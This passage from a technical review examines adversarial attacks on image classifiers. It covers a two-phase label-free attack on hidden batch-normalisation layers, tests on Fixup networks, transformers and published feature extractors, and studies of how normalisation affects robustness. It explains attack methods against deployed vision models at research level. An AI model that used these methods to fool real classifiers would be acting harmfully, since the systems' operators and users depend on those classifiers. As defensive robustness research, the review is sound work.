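The attacker wants to turn the representation away from its clean value $z_0$, but he can't start by following the gradient of the angle. The cosine of the angle between two vectors is highest when they coincide, so its gradient is zero at the clean image. The attack therefore has two phases:

1. For 20 steps, change the image so as to shrink $\|h_i(x')\|_2$.
2. For another 20 steps, change it so as to lower the cosine

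$$\frac{z_0^\top h_i(x')}{\|z_0\|_2\,\|h_i(x')\|_2}.$$

Each step follows the sign of the gradient and stays within an $\ell_\infty$ budget, as in PGD. The attacker averages the gradient signs from the last two blocks he can access. Steps in the first phase are a fortieth of the normal size, so this phase changes each value in the scaled image by at most 0.005.

Shrinking the vector is a reasonable first step because the straight line from $z_0$ to $-z_0$ runs through the origin. But a representation that moved exactly along this line would keep its direction until it reached the origin, and the second phase would still have no gradient to follow. The first phase helps only because the representation strays from the line. For example, suppose a "network" outputs its two input numbers unchanged, and the attack starts at $(1, 0.1)$. A sign step lowers both numbers by the same amount, say to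 $(0.95, 0.05)$, which turns the vector from 5.7 degrees above the horizontal axis to 3.0 degrees. In a real network, there may also be no image whose representation lies on the line.

Any small disturbance might therefore work as well as shrinking. Varying the first phase from 5 to 30 steps changed the accuracy of five ResNets by less than two points in either direction, with no trend. Ghose and colleagues also retrained three ResNets with an extra operation that gives every representation exactly the same length, and the attack worked slightly better on them. If the attacker read the representation after that operation, shrinking it was impossible, and the first phase would have followed only the signs of rounding errors, which are random noise. The paper doesn't specify whether the attacker read it before or after the operation.

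The budgets are smaller than they look because Ghose and colleagues set $\epsilon$ after the usual preprocessing, which divides each colour channel by a standard deviation of about 0.225 for pixel values from 0 to 1. A budget of 0.03 therefore allows a change of $0.03 \times 0.225 = 0.00675$, or about 1.7 of the 255 steps in an 8-bit image. Their larger budgets of 0.06 and 0.1 allow about 3.4 and 5.7 steps. The figures below are for ImageNet classifiers and a budget of 0.03 unless stated otherwise.

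### Depth

The clearest evidence that depth matters comes from giving the attacker more and more of the same network. The table shows accuracy after the attack. ResNet-18 has 8 residual blocks, and the other two networks have 16 each.

| Share of blocks available to the attacker | ResNet-18 | ResNet-34 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | not tested | 54.5% | 65.5% |
| 56% | not tested | 35.8% | 53.1% |
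| 63% | 47.6% | 26.2% | 38.1% |
| 69% | not tested | 13.2% | 24.6% |
| 75% | 22.6% | 6.4% | 8.6% |
| 81% | not tested | 6.3% | 7.2% |
| 88% | 7.8% | 5.9% | 5.4% |
| 94% | not tested | 5.7% | 3.0% |
| 100% | 2.8% | 5.2% | 2.4% |

Every additional block made the attack stronger, but in the two deeper networks most of the gain came within the first three-quarters of the blocks. ResNet-34 lost 48 points of accuracy between blocks 8 and 12, and only about one more point between blocks 12 and 16. In ResNet-18, accuracy was still falling at the last block.

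All of these attacks reached at least the halfway point of the network, so the table doesn't show how vulnerable the early layers are. The contrast between layers also depends on the budget. At a budget of 0.1, which is still under six steps out of 255, an attacker with access to only half of ResNet-34 reduced its accuracy to 5.0%.

Ghose and colleagues think these results agree with the 50 to 80% range for the Intermediate Level Attack. But that range is for fooling other networks, while the label-free attack targets the network whose layers the attacker holds. The label-free attack's steady improvement up to the last block is closer to what Huang's team found when they attacked the source network itself.

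Attacks may work better at deeper layers for a reason unrelated to BN. An attacker who doesn't know the back part can't be sure it will respond to a given change. A change made after block 8 of ResNet-50 passes through eight more blocks, which can dampen or discard it, while a change made after block 16 passes through only an averaging step and one linear layer, and the direction of the vector largely determines the class. We would therefore expect a blind attack to do better near the output of almost any classifier. Showing that BN is responsible for the trend would require repeating the sweep on networks without BN, but Ghose and colleagues report attacks on those networks at only one depth.

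### Do the lengths concentrate?

Ghose and colleagues explain this by saying that deeper representations come closer to the ideal sphere. They cite a theorem by Daneshmand and colleagues that, in deep linear networks with random weights, BN makes the representations approach independent Gaussians exponentially fast as depth grows. The theorem doesn't cover trained networks with nonlinear units, so Ghose and colleagues measured what happens in them.

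In ResNet-18, the average absolute correlation between units fell from 0.41 to 0.32 and then to 0.19 over the last three groups of blocks. A second measure, the "dispersion ratio", divides the spread of $\|z\|_2^2$ across images by the spread that independent Gaussian units with the same average would have. A ratio of 1 matches the Gaussian ideal, and a ratio of 0 would mean that every $z$ lies on a sphere centred at the origin.

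| Networks and depth | ResNet-18 | ResNet-34 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| With BN, a quarter of the way | 2.32 | 2.22 | 2.42 |
| With BN, three quarters | 1.68 | 1.86 | 1.74 |
| Fixup, a quarter of the way | 4.28 | 4.67 | 5.22 |
| Fixup, three quarters | 2.84 | 4.05 | 3.68 |

Within each network, the ratio moves towards 1 with depth, as the theory predicts. The comparison between BN and Fixup is less reliable, because the ratio depends on the scale of the activations. Multiplying all activations by ten increases $\|z\|_2^2$ and its spread a hundredfold, but increases the Gaussian spread, which is $\sqrt{2m}$ for an average squared length of $m$, only tenfold. The ratio is then ten times higher, although the vectors lie as close to a sphere as before. Only BN fixes the scale, so the higher Fixup ratios could simply reflect larger activations.

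The correlations and the ratios are also hard to reconcile. For jointly Gaussian units with variance 1, the dispersion ratio is about

$$\sqrt{1 + (d-1)\,\overline{\rho^2}},$$

where $\overline{\rho^2}$ is the average squared correlation between two units. Three quarters of the way through ResNet-18 there are 256 channels. Even a correlation of 0.19 would then give a ratio of at least 3.2, almost twice the measured 1.68. Either the units are not jointly Gaussian or the two measurements used different vectors. This matters more for the theory than for the attack. With 256 units, a ratio of 1.68 means that the lengths vary by about 7%, which is close enough to a sphere for the attacker's purposes.

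### Networks without batch normalisation

To test whether BN is responsible, Ghose and colleagues trained Fixup versions of five ResNets and attacked both the BN and Fixup versions at about three quarters of their depth. In the table, "label-free" refers to the two-phase attack.

| Network | With BN, clean | With BN, label-free | Fixup, clean | Fixup, label-free | Fixup, FGSM | Fixup, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
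| ResNet-18 | 69.8% | 23.4% | 68.2% | 67.0% | 2.1% | 0.03% |
| ResNet-34 | 73.3% | 7.2% | 70.5% | 70.0% | 3.7% | 0.11% |
| ResNet-50 | 76.1% | 14.0% | 72.9% | 72.9% | 5.3% | 0.09% |
| ResNet-101 | 77.4% | 7.0% | 73.6% | 73.3% | 6.4% | 0.14% |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 5.0% | 73.9% | 73.6% | 6.6% | 0.12% |

The label-free attack lowered ResNet-50's accuracy by 62 points with batch normalisation (BN) and by almost nothing without it. With a budget of 0.1, the attack reduced accuracy to 0.4% for the BN version and 61.7% for the Fixup version. Under random noise of the same size, the Fixup version's accuracy was 71.6%, so the attack does affect Fixup networks, but only weakly.

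Ghose and colleagues conclude that removing BN "completely fixes this mode of vulnerability", but it protects only against this one attack. FGSM and PGD broke the BN-free Fixup networks about as thoroughly as those with BN. Under FGSM, ResNet-50's accuracy was 5.3% without BN and 8.2% with it. These results give little support to the claim in *Batch Normalization is a Cause of Adversarial Vulnerability* (2019) that BN also weakens networks against ordinary attacks.

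The PGD column shows that the Fixup ResNet-50 misclassifies nearly every image PGD alters. Each altered image passes through block 12, so for nearly every image, some change to the image within the budget moves the representation there to a point the remaining blocks misclassify. Disrupting the representation in this way is no harder than in the BN network, at least for an attacker who knows the label and the whole network. The two kinds of network differ in whether an attacker without that knowledge finds such a change.

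Ghose and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 with BN for 20 epochs on an equal mix of FGSM, PGD and their own label-free attack, after which it kept 22.6% accuracy under the label-free attack. PGD reduces the Fixup network, which has no BN, to 0.09% accuracy, so it seems unlikely that leaving out BN gives far more real protection than training against the attack itself. The label-free attack more probably fails on Fixup networks for a reason specific to that attack.

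The most likely reason is that Fixup networks lack the centring that BN provides. Suppose two images have the representations $(10, 1)$ and $(10, -1)$. The angle between them is only about 11 degrees, because both contain the same large first entry. If we subtract their mean, $(10, 0)$, they point in opposite directions. BN subtracts the mean automatically, but in a Fixup network the shared part may remain. If it does, shrinking a vector moves it towards an origin that is far from all the data, and the angle between two vectors reflects little of what distinguishes the images.

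An attacker can solve this problem by estimating the mean from a sample of images. Pulfer, Belousov and colleagues (2025) do this in *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models* because the features of some models are not centred on the origin. In a different experiment, Ghose's team also estimated a mean, from 5,000 samples, to attack a linear layer that follows BN. They don't report trying this on the Fixup networks. That would be the most informative test to add, along with measuring how far the angle moved in the failed attacks.

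In addition, Ghose and colleagues trained only the Fixup networks themselves and downloaded the BN networks already trained. The Fixup networks' clean accuracy was up to 4.4 points lower. That difference is much too small to explain the gap under attack, but other details of training could have contributed to the gap.

### The BN layer or the BN network

Ghose and colleagues tested whether BN layers are the most vulnerable, rather than just whether networks with BN are vulnerable, by moving the attack to other layers of the same networks. At test time BN only rescales and shifts each channel, so a layer immediately before it, or after a further linear layer, has nearly the same geometry as the BN output. They therefore also attacked a layer separated from the BN output by a nonlinear operation. The table compares the ResNet-50 results with those of simpler attacks.

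| Attack on ResNet-50 | Remaining accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 76.1% |
| Random noise in the image | 75.8% |
| Naive attack on a randomly chosen layer | 25.4% |
| Best of seven earlier attacks, with labels removed | 22.7% |
| Two-phase attack, layer not linearly tied to BN | 17.3% |
| Two-phase attack, linear layer after BN | 14.8% |
| Two-phase attack, BN output | 14.0% |
| Two-phase attack on the Fixup version | 72.9% |

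Targeting BN strengthens the attack by 3.3 points on ResNet-50 and by between 3 and 4.5 points on all five ResNets. This consistency suggests that the effect is real, but it is small compared with the 59-point gap between the BN network and the Fixup version. It is also smaller than an unexplained difference within the paper. The same attack on ResNet-50, with access to 12 blocks, leaves 14.0% in the main results but 8.6% in the depth sweep, and the confidence intervals don't overlap.

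If BN matters, then, its presence in the network matters more than its exact position. The comparison of layers is imperfect, though, because every layer in these networks receives its input from earlier BN layers, and a layer one nonlinear step away from BN may keep much of the regularity that BN creates.

The naive attack is stronger evidence against the geometric explanation. It starts from a random disturbance, picks a random ReLU layer for each image and pushes the representation as far as possible in ordinary distance. It doesn't use a sphere, an angle or BN, yet it lowers ResNet-50's accuracy by 51 points, compared with 62 for the two-phase attack. Without the label-dependent part of their loss, the seven earlier attacks mostly work in a similar way, and the best of them did slightly better than the naive attack. The geometry improves the attack, but label-free attacks on these networks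 are effective without it.

Ghose and colleagues report no results on Fixup networks for the naive attack or the seven earlier ones. If the naive attack also failed there, BN would be a cause of vulnerability to label-free attacks in general. If it worked, the Fixup result would have more to do with measuring angles from the wrong origin.

The same experiment casts some doubt on the role of depth. About half of ResNet-50's ReLU layers lie in its first eight blocks, so if the random choice covered the whole network evenly, the attack targeted those early layers for around half of the images. Since overall accuracy was 25.4%, accuracy on that half was at most about 51%, even if the attack succeeded on every image in the other half. That is lower than the 65.5% left by the two-phase attack at block 8. Either early layers are more vulnerable than the depth sweep suggests, or the random choice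 covered only later layers. The paper doesn't specify which layers it covered.

Ghose and colleagues also tried a more informed first phase, which moves the representation towards that of an image with a different label. This left ResNet-50 with 13.6% and ResNet-34 with 12.2%, compared with 14.0% and 7.2% for the usual attack. The informed version was better on two of the five ResNets and worse on three. An attacker can therefore do about as well without a second image, though the benefit of using one varies a good deal between networks.

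Altered images from the two-phase attack also fooled VGG16, which had no BN in the version tested. The paper reports these results only as differences from PGD. With a budget of 0.1, images made on four ResNets were 7.5 to 10.5 points more effective against VGG16 than PGD's images. The attacker found these changes using BN networks, but they exploit something that a network without BN shares. Huang's team had seen the same advantage for hidden-layer attacks when images have to transfer to another network.

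### EfficientNets and vision transformers

EfficientNets, a family of compact convolutional networks, use BN in every block. The label-free attack was effective against all five that Ghose and colleagues tested. They could not build versions without BN for comparison because Fixup doesn't apply to this design. Vision transformers (ViTs) use LN instead, so they are a better test of whether the attack needs BN. The table compares some of these models with ResNet-50.

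| Model | Clean | FGSM | PGD | Label-free | Label-free, budget 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.1% | 8.2% | 0.03% | 14.0% | 0.4% |
| EfficientNet-B1 | 78.4% | 21.3% | 0.4% | 11.5% | 0.2% |
| EfficientNet-B5 | 83.8% | 42.0% | 0.8% | 16.2% | 0.1% |
| ViT-B/16 | 81.1% | 45.5% | 21.8% | 38.2% | 16.7% |
| ViT-L/16 | 79.7% | 55.4% | 15.9% | 38.4% | 14.5% |

The label-free attack was stronger than FGSM on every model tested except ResNet-50, but it takes 40 steps and FGSM takes only one. PGD, which also takes 40 steps but uses the label, was stronger than the label-free attack on all the models. At the smallest budget, the transformers were harder to fool with the label-free attack than the convolutional networks were, but they still lost about half of their accuracy.

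For LN, the argument about the sphere holds exactly. Without its learned scale and shift, LN gives the entries of each vector a mean of zero and a squared length of $d$, for every image and not just on average. The attacker can't shrink a vector whose length is always $\sqrt{d}$, so the first phase has almost no gradient to follow, only what comes from rounding errors and the tiny constant in LN's denominator. The attack on transformers must therefore have read the representation somewhere else, relied on the learned scale and shift, or started from what amounts to noise. Ghose and colleagues don't specify which layers they attacked in the transformers.

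They are also inconsistent about what the results mean. The abstract describes the attack as successful against LN, but in the limitations section they say that it doesn't easily extend to LN and that they don't claim success against networks without BN. The measurements support the abstract. A drop from 81% to 38% is much more than noise of this size causes in any of their other networks.

Pulfer and colleagues give stronger evidence that label-free attacks don't need batch normalisation. They attacked the output of DINOv2, a vision transformer used as a general-purpose feature extractor, by lowering the cosine similarity between the clean and altered features after subtracting the mean. They didn't use a separate phase to shrink the vector. The smallest DINOv2 model normally classified photographs with 96.3% accuracy. Attacking its class token, the vector that summarises the image, reduced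 this to 7.9%, and attacking the vectors for the individual patches reduced it to 0.1%. An attack that used the label and the classifier reduced it to 0.0%.

The typical pixel change in that experiment was about 2.6 steps out of 255, which falls between the two smaller budgets of Ghose and colleagues. PGD reduced their transformers' accuracy to 12 to 17% at the larger of these two budgets. The models and datasets differ, but the contrast suggests that some of the transformers' apparent robustness in the earlier experiment comes from attacks that were weaker than they could have been.

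### Attacks through published feature extractors

Ghose and colleagues used ResNets trained on ImageNet to simulate an attack through published layers. They froze every layer before the last group of blocks, then trained that group and a new linear classifier on another dataset. The attacker had no access to the retrained part.

The label-free attack reduced ResNet-50's accuracy on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, from 71.2% to 2.3%. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell from 91.2% to 15.0%, not far above the 10% expected from guessing. FGSM, which used the label and the whole network, was less effective on both datasets, leaving accuracy at 29.3% on CIFAR-100 and 53.0% on CIFAR-10. But FGSM was more effective on a dataset of bird species, where it reduced accuracy from 61.0% to 1.2%, compared with 10.3% for the label-free attack.

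Other groups have since found the same vulnerability in different models. In *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability*, Arakelyan, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025) trained 352 classifiers on top of 21 public feature extractors, including ResNets and transformers. Their "backbone attack" adds random noise to an image, then alters it further to increase the angle between the extractor's outputs for the original and altered images. The noise avoids the zero gradient at the start, as Ghose's first phase does. On average, the attack was nearly as successful as one with access to the complete classifier. *Attacking Attention of Foundation Models Disrupts Downstream Tasks* (2025) describes a label-free attack on transformers that disturbs both the final features and the attention, the mechanism by which tokens exchange information.

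These experiments confirm that published layers are enough to attack a classifier, but they don't test the claim about deep BN layers. Pulfer and colleagues attacked the extractor's output, as did Arakelyan and colleagues, and neither group compared depths or kinds of normalisation. Ghose and colleagues released their code, but as of late 2026 nobody seems to have independently repeated the Fixup comparison.

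How much the company retrains may matter more than the normalisation. When Pulfer and colleagues left DINOv2 frozen under a new classifier, their attack reduced accuracy on ten classes of photographs to 0.2%. Fine-tuning it with LoRA, which trains small matrices added to the frozen weights, raised this only to 10.4%. After they fine-tuned all the weights, accuracy against images made with the published version was 92.4%, and it was 87.3% and 84.5% for two other extractors. But Arakelyan and colleagues report that their backbone attack remained highly effective whether or not the target's developers had retrained all the weights. The two studies used different extractors and datasets, so it is unclear how far full fine-tuning protects in general.

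## Networks trained with and without batch normalisation

Ghose and colleagues compared networks with and without BN mainly under an attack that uses no labels. Other researchers have compared them under ordinary input attacks such as PGD, in which the attacker knows the correct label and the whole network. These experiments test the network from end to end, so they combine the effects of the front and back parts.

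Suppose one network's front part multiplies a perturbation by ten and its back part halves it, while another network's front part halves it and its back part multiplies it by ten. An input attack does the same damage to both, but a direct attack on layer $i$, where the two parts meet, is twenty times as effective in the second. Comparing networks under input attacks can therefore show whether BN makes a network easier to fool, but not which layer is vulnerable.

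### Ordinary training

In *Batch Normalization is a Cause of Adversarial Vulnerability*, Galloway, Golubeva and colleagues trained image classifiers with and without batch normalisation, using several random seeds, and attacked them with 20 steps of projected gradient descent. They also attacked pretrained ImageNet models from a public library. Converted to the 0–255 pixel scale, their $\ell_\infty$ limits on the change to each pixel value were about 4 for SVHN, 2 for CIFAR-10 and 0.6 for ImageNet.

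| Network and dataset | Clean, no BN | Clean, BN | PGD, no BN | PGD, BN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG8, SVHN | 92.6% | 94.5% | 27.1% | 10% |
| VGG8, CIFAR-10 | 87.9% | 88.7% | 52.9% | 35.7% |
| WideResNet-28-10, CIFAR-10 | 94.6% | 95.9% | 20.3% | 14.9% |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 90.4% | 91.5% | 32.8% | 22.0% |

The ImageNet figures are top-5 accuracies, which count an answer as correct if the right class is among the five the network scores highest. BN lowered the four VGG models' top-1 accuracy under attack by only 2.4 to 4.2 points. The WideResNet "without" BN uses Fixup and still has one BN layer before the classifier, so that row compares one BN layer with many.

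BN also reduced accuracy under random noise by 5 to 12 points on SVHN and CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, however, VGG-16's top-5 accuracy under noise was higher with BN (65.4%) than without it (60.7%). Sensitivity to noise and to PGD can thus change in opposite directions.

This difference may have arisen only because PGD had better gradients to follow in the BN networks. To check, Galloway and colleagues made adversarial images on VGG-11, with and without BN, and tested them on other VGG models. VGG-13 with BN had 42.9% accuracy on images made without BN, while VGG-13 without BN had 58.2% accuracy on images made with BN. They took this as confirmation that BN weakens a network, but the comparison changes both the source and the target network at once.

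The results differ when the source is held fixed. Against images from the BN-free source, VGG-13 kept 42.9% accuracy with BN and 37.8% without, so the BN network was harder to fool. Against images from the BN source, the order reversed, and VGG-13 kept 45.0% with BN and 58.2% without. VGG-16 and VGG-19 show the same pattern. Images seem to transfer better between networks of the same kind, and the BN-free source was stronger against all six targets. The transfer test therefore gives little support to the claim that BN makes the target weaker.

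Benz, Zhang and Kweon (2021), in *Batch Normalization Increases Adversarial Vulnerability and Decreases Adversarial Transferability*, confirmed that adversarial images transfer better when they are made on a network without batch normalisation (BN). Images made on a ResNet-50 with BN fooled six ImageNet classifiers, including the source network, 74.2% of the time on average. The average rose to 90.3% when the source network had no BN.

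The same paper has the broadest comparison of normalisation layers. Besides BN and LN, it covers instance normalisation (IN), which normalises each channel of each image separately, and group normalisation (GN), which normalises groups of channels within each image. Neither depends on the other images in the batch. The table shows accuracy under PGD with an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.25.

| Dataset and network | None | BN | IN | LN | GN |
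|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, VGG11 | 63.9% | 51.2% | 45.8% | 56.8% | 56.4% |
| SVHN, VGG16 | 62.2% | 52.9% | 47.4% | 59.6% | 59.5% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG11 | 51.3% | 39.3% | 31.4% | 42.4% | 39.4% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG16 | 34.0% | 28.6% | 13.4% | 28.9% | 26.7% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet50 | 29.2% | 9.2% | 10.8% | 7.2% | 6.4% |
| ImageNet, ResNet18 | 30.4% | 16.8% | 14.3% | 19.7% | 19.8% |
| ImageNet, ResNet50 | 28.0% | 19.5% | 13.7% | 17.4% | 20.3% |

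The network without normalisation was the most robust in every row. LN and GN each did better than BN in five of the seven rows, often by very little, and IN did worse than BN in six. BN is therefore not unusually harmful. LN, GN and IN also lowered robustness even though they normalise each image separately, so errors in BN's stored averages can't be the whole cause.

The size of the effect depends heavily on the attack budget. An $\ell_2$ budget of 0.25, spread evenly over a standard ImageNet photograph, changes each pixel value by about a sixth of a step on a 255-step scale. When Benz and colleagues allowed a full step under the $\ell_\infty$ norm, ResNet-50 kept 2.2% accuracy without BN and 0.5% with it. Leaving out BN helps, but the advantage disappears before a person would notice the attack. This helps to explain why the Fixup ResNets of the 2023 study were no more robust to FGSM than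 their BN counterparts at a larger budget of about 1.7 steps.

Benz and his co-authors also tracked a ResNet18 as it trained on CIFAR-10. For each image, they measured the cosine between the gradient of the loss at the image and the gradient after a slight random change to it. A value near 1 means that the loss is nearly linear around the image, which tends to go with robustness. During ordinary training, the cosine fell as clean accuracy rose, and it was lower with BN throughout. They suggest that networks first learn robust features and later add useful but fragile ones, and that BN helps them learn the fragile ones.

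### Other differences between the networks

Removing BN usually forces other changes to training, often including a lower learning rate, which determines how far each step moves the weights. Galloway's team used the same rate for VGG8 with and without BN in their main experiment on CIFAR-10, and accuracy under PGD was 17 points lower with BN. When they gave the BN version a rate ten times as high and trained both versions for longer, its accuracy was still 15 points lower (40.6% with BN, 55.6% without). The learning rate is therefore unlikely to explain the gap, at least in this network.

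Higher clean accuracy may also contribute to BN's effect, because networks that classify more images correctly sometimes do so by relying on details that an attacker can easily change. BN raised clean accuracy in every pair that Benz and colleagues tested. But in ResNet-50 on ImageNet, two other normalisation layers lowered robustness without raising clean accuracy. The network's clean accuracy was 71.1% with LN and 71.6% without normalisation, while its accuracy under attack was 17.4% with LN and 28.0% without. With IN, it was less accurate than the unnormalised network on both clean and attacked images.

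Weight decay, a penalty on large weights during training, is harder to rule out. BN changes what this penalty does. If all the weights feeding a BN layer shrink by a factor $c$, the layer's input, mean and standard deviation shrink by the same factor, so

$$\frac{c\,x - c\,\mu_B}{c\,\sigma_B} = \frac{x - \mu_B}{\sigma_B},$$

apart from the tiny constant $\kappa$. The weights become smaller but the network computes the same function. Two networks trained with the same weight decay, one with BN and one without, are therefore not equally regularised.

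Galloway and colleagues measured how much weight decay can matter in a small fully connected network for MNIST, with two hidden layers and BN on at most one of them. They enlarged the digits from 28 to 56 pixels across and allowed a budget of 0.1:

| Training | No BN | BN |
|---|---|---|
| Without weight decay | 53.2% | 8.6% |
| With weight decay | 87.9% | 66.2% |

A single BN layer was enough to reduce robustness severely. But the network with both BN and weight decay was more robust than the network with neither, although its clean accuracy was about two points lower than with BN alone. How a network is regularised can therefore matter more than whether it contains BN. When both networks had the same weight decay penalty, the one with BN was still about 22 points less robust, though the scaling argument means that the same penalty can affect the two networks differently.

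Weight decay also removed most of the dependence on image size. By Goodfellow's argument, a fixed budget should do more damage in larger images if the average size of the weights stays the same. Enlarging the digits from 56 to 84 pixels reduced the accuracy of the network without BN from 53.2% to 47.6% when it had no weight decay, but accuracy stayed at 87.9% with weight decay. The accuracy of the BN network with weight decay fell only from 66.2% to 65.1%.

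Initialisation matters too. Awais, Shamshad and Bae (2020), in *Towards an Adversarially Robust Normalization Approach*, trained four versions of ResNet20 on CIFAR-10:

| Version | Clean | PGD | Carlini–Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|
| No normalisation | 82.9% | 29.0% | 28.5% |
| Fixup | 91.4% | 39.0% | 17.9% |
| LN | 89.4% | 30.1% | 31.1% |
| BN | 92.1% | 23.8% | 23.7% |

The plain and Fixup versions differ by ten points under PGD, a larger gap than the one between the LN and BN versions. The plain network's low clean accuracy suggests that it trained poorly, possibly because Awais and colleagues reduced the learning rate tenfold for networks that would not otherwise converge. They write that all the alternatives outperform BN under attack, but Fixup did worse than BN under the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest successful change. The ranking of normalisation methods can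 therefore depend on the attack as well as the training.

Benz's team measured how several other factors affected the cosine between nearby gradients. Changing a network's width, depth, learning rate, weight decay or optimiser had much less effect than removing BN. Replacing BN with Fixup also raised the cosine, with almost no difference in clean accuracy. This strengthens the case against BN, but the cosine is only a proxy for accuracy under attack. The small effect of weight decay contrasts with its large effect in Galloway's MNIST network.

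Galloway and colleagues studied the combined effect of depth and batch size in fully connected MNIST networks with 384 units per layer. With batch normalisation (BN), very deep networks could not learn, and the maximum trainable depth increased with batch size, then levelled off at around 40 layers. Larger batches made BN networks of up to about 25 layers less robust, though these networks still classified clean digits well. Without BN, they found no trade-off between accuracy and robustness as batch size changed, and deeper networks were more robust.

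The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of batch size, because the learning rate rose in proportion to it. The benefit of depth also doesn't carry over to the team's convolutional networks for CIFAR-10, where accuracy under PGD without BN fell from 55.6% with 8 layers to 40.3% with 13. Comparing networks of different depths also doesn't show which of their layers is weakest.

### Adversarial training

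In adversarial training, the effect of BN depends on whether training uses only attacked images or clean ones as well. Practitioners often add clean images because accuracy on them otherwise suffers. When Benz and colleagues trained ResNet18 on attacked images alone, BN made no difference to its robustness. Sridhar, Sitawarin and Wagner found that BN helped in *Mitigating Adversarial Training Instability with Batch Normalization* (2021). The table gives their results on CIFAR-10, with accuracy under AutoAttack in the last two columns.

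| Network, training images and test budget | Clean, no BN | Clean, BN | AutoAttack, no BN | AutoAttack, BN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large CNN, attacked only, 8/255 | 65.1% | 75.5% | 34.5% | 39.4% |
| Large CNN, attacked only, 16/255 | 38.9% | 54.2% | 16.9% | 22.5% |
| ResNet-18, attacked only, 16/255 | 55.8% | 66.4% | 21.3% | 24.3% |
| ResNet-18, clean and attacked, 16/255 | 81.1% | 51.3% | 16.5% | 12.5% |

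Batch normalisation (BN) stabilised training on attacked images. On MNIST at the largest attack budget, the network without BN failed to train, while the version with it kept 94.1% accuracy under AutoAttack. BN also greatly improved clean accuracy, which suggests that the networks without it hadn't learned as well. When the training set included both clean and attacked images, BN reduced clean and adversarial accuracy.

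Xie and Yuille (2019), in *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale*, found this problem in ResNet-152 on ImageNet. They attacked the network with 2,000 steps of PGD and perturbations of up to 16/255. The attack had to make the network predict a randomly chosen wrong class, which is harder than causing just any error. Accuracy under attack was 20.9% after training on equal numbers of clean and attacked images, and 39.2% after training on attacked images alone.

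They then gave the network two sets of BN layers, one for clean images and one for attacked images, which shared all the other weights. With the set for attacked images, accuracy under attack was 38.3%, so including clean images in training now did little harm. With the set for clean images, clean accuracy was 79.3%, slightly above that of an ordinarily trained network. But the operator of a real classifier doesn't know which images an attacker has altered, so they have to choose between the two sets. Xie and Yuille concluded that clean and attacked images have such different statistics that one set of averages cannot work for both.

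A later experiment suggests that the learned scale and shift matter more than the averages. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (*Towards Understanding Dual BN In Hybrid Adversarial Training*, 2024) separated the two in a ResNet18 trained on both clean and attacked CIFAR-10 images. The rows with separate parts use the part trained on attacked images.

| BN layers | PGD, 8/255 | AutoAttack, 8/255 | AutoAttack, 16/255 |
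|---|---|---|---|
| Everything shared | 49.8% | 7.0% | 0.5% |
| Separate averages, shared scale and shift | 49.4% | 43.0% | 10.6% |
| Shared averages, separate scale and shift | 51.0% | 44.6% | 23.4% |
| Everything separate | 51.3% | 46.2% | 23.1% |

At the smaller budget, using either separate averages or a separate scale and shift solved most of the problem. At the larger budget, separate averages helped much less than a separate scale and shift. Normalising the attacked images with averages from clean images also did little harm, which is hard to reconcile with Xie and Yuille's explanation.

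In the first row, the shared network's accuracy was within two points of the best network's under ten steps of PGD, but fell to almost zero under AutoAttack. Most comparisons of networks with and without BN use PGD or similar attacks, so some of the differences they report could change under stronger attacks. This is less of a concern for ordinarily trained networks, since accuracy fell by only 0.4 points when Galloway and colleagues doubled the number of PGD steps against a version of VGG16 with BN.

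With fully separate sets of BN layers, the same network kept 51.3% accuracy under PGD with one set and 0.3% with the other, although the convolutional weights were identical. Vlaar (2025) notes in *BatchNorm Layers have an Outsized Effect on Adversarial Robustness* that BN layers typically contain less than 0.2% of a network's trainable parameters. At test time, they only rescale and shift each channel. One possible explanation is that the robust set scales down channels that react strongly to small changes in the image. Whatever the reason, the choice of scale and shift can make a network robust or defenceless, so the presence of BN doesn't determine how vulnerable a network is.

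The harm from mixed training also varies between experiments that look alike. At 16/255 with shared BN, Zhang's ResNet18 had 93.7% clean accuracy and 0.5% under AutoAttack, while Sridhar's had 51.3% and 12.5%. Zhang's network had in effect learned only the clean task, while Sridhar's had learned neither task well. Details such as batch composition may be responsible.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Removing Batch Normalization Boosts Adversarial Training*, removed BN instead of duplicating it. They trained ResNet-50 on equal shares of clean and attacked ImageNet images, with an attack budget of 8/255. Removing BN raised clean accuracy from 59.3% to 74.1% and accuracy under PGD from 13.6% to 22.5% (the abstract gives 23.6%). Accuracy under a fast version of AutoAttack rose less, from 6.2% to 9.4%. Ordinary training with BN gave 76.1% clean accuracy and no robustness.

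The BN-free networks still normalise their weights throughout training, giving each unit's weights a mean of zero and a fixed spread, which controls the activations without batch statistics. The two designs therefore differ in more than BN. The baseline is also weak, because BN networks do much better when trained on attacked images alone or with separate BN layers. Wang and colleagues compared their ResNet-26 with a separate-BN version. With the two BN sets mixed so that both networks had about 6.3% accuracy under an improved PGD attack, clean accuracy was 70.1% for the BN-free network and 57.1% for the separate-BN network.

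A control with instance normalisation (IN) suggests that mixed statistics explain only part of the gain. IN normalises each image separately, so clean and attacked images can't distort each other's averages. Replacing BN with IN in ResNet-26 raised clean accuracy from 52.7% to 56.8% and accuracy under PGD from 10.6% to 11.1%, while the design without normalisation layers reached 70.1% and 12.2%. Most of that design's advantage must come from something else, such as the rescaled weights or other features of the architecture.

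### Changing the normalisation layer

Awais and colleagues attributed BN's vulnerability to its stored averages in ordinary training too. At test time, they replaced these averages with the mean and variance of the attacked batch, without retraining the network. ResNet20's accuracy on CIFAR-10 under PGD rose from 23.1% to 46.6%, while its clean accuracy fell from 92.1% to 87.2%. However, the method works only with large batches (they used 128 images), and it makes the prediction for each image depend on the others in the batch. The test would also be fair only if the attacker had optimised the images against the modified network.

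To reduce the dependence on batch size, they designed RobustNorm, which divides by a power of the range of the activations:

$$y = \frac{x - \mu_B}{(\max x - \min x)^p}, \qquad p = 0.2.$$

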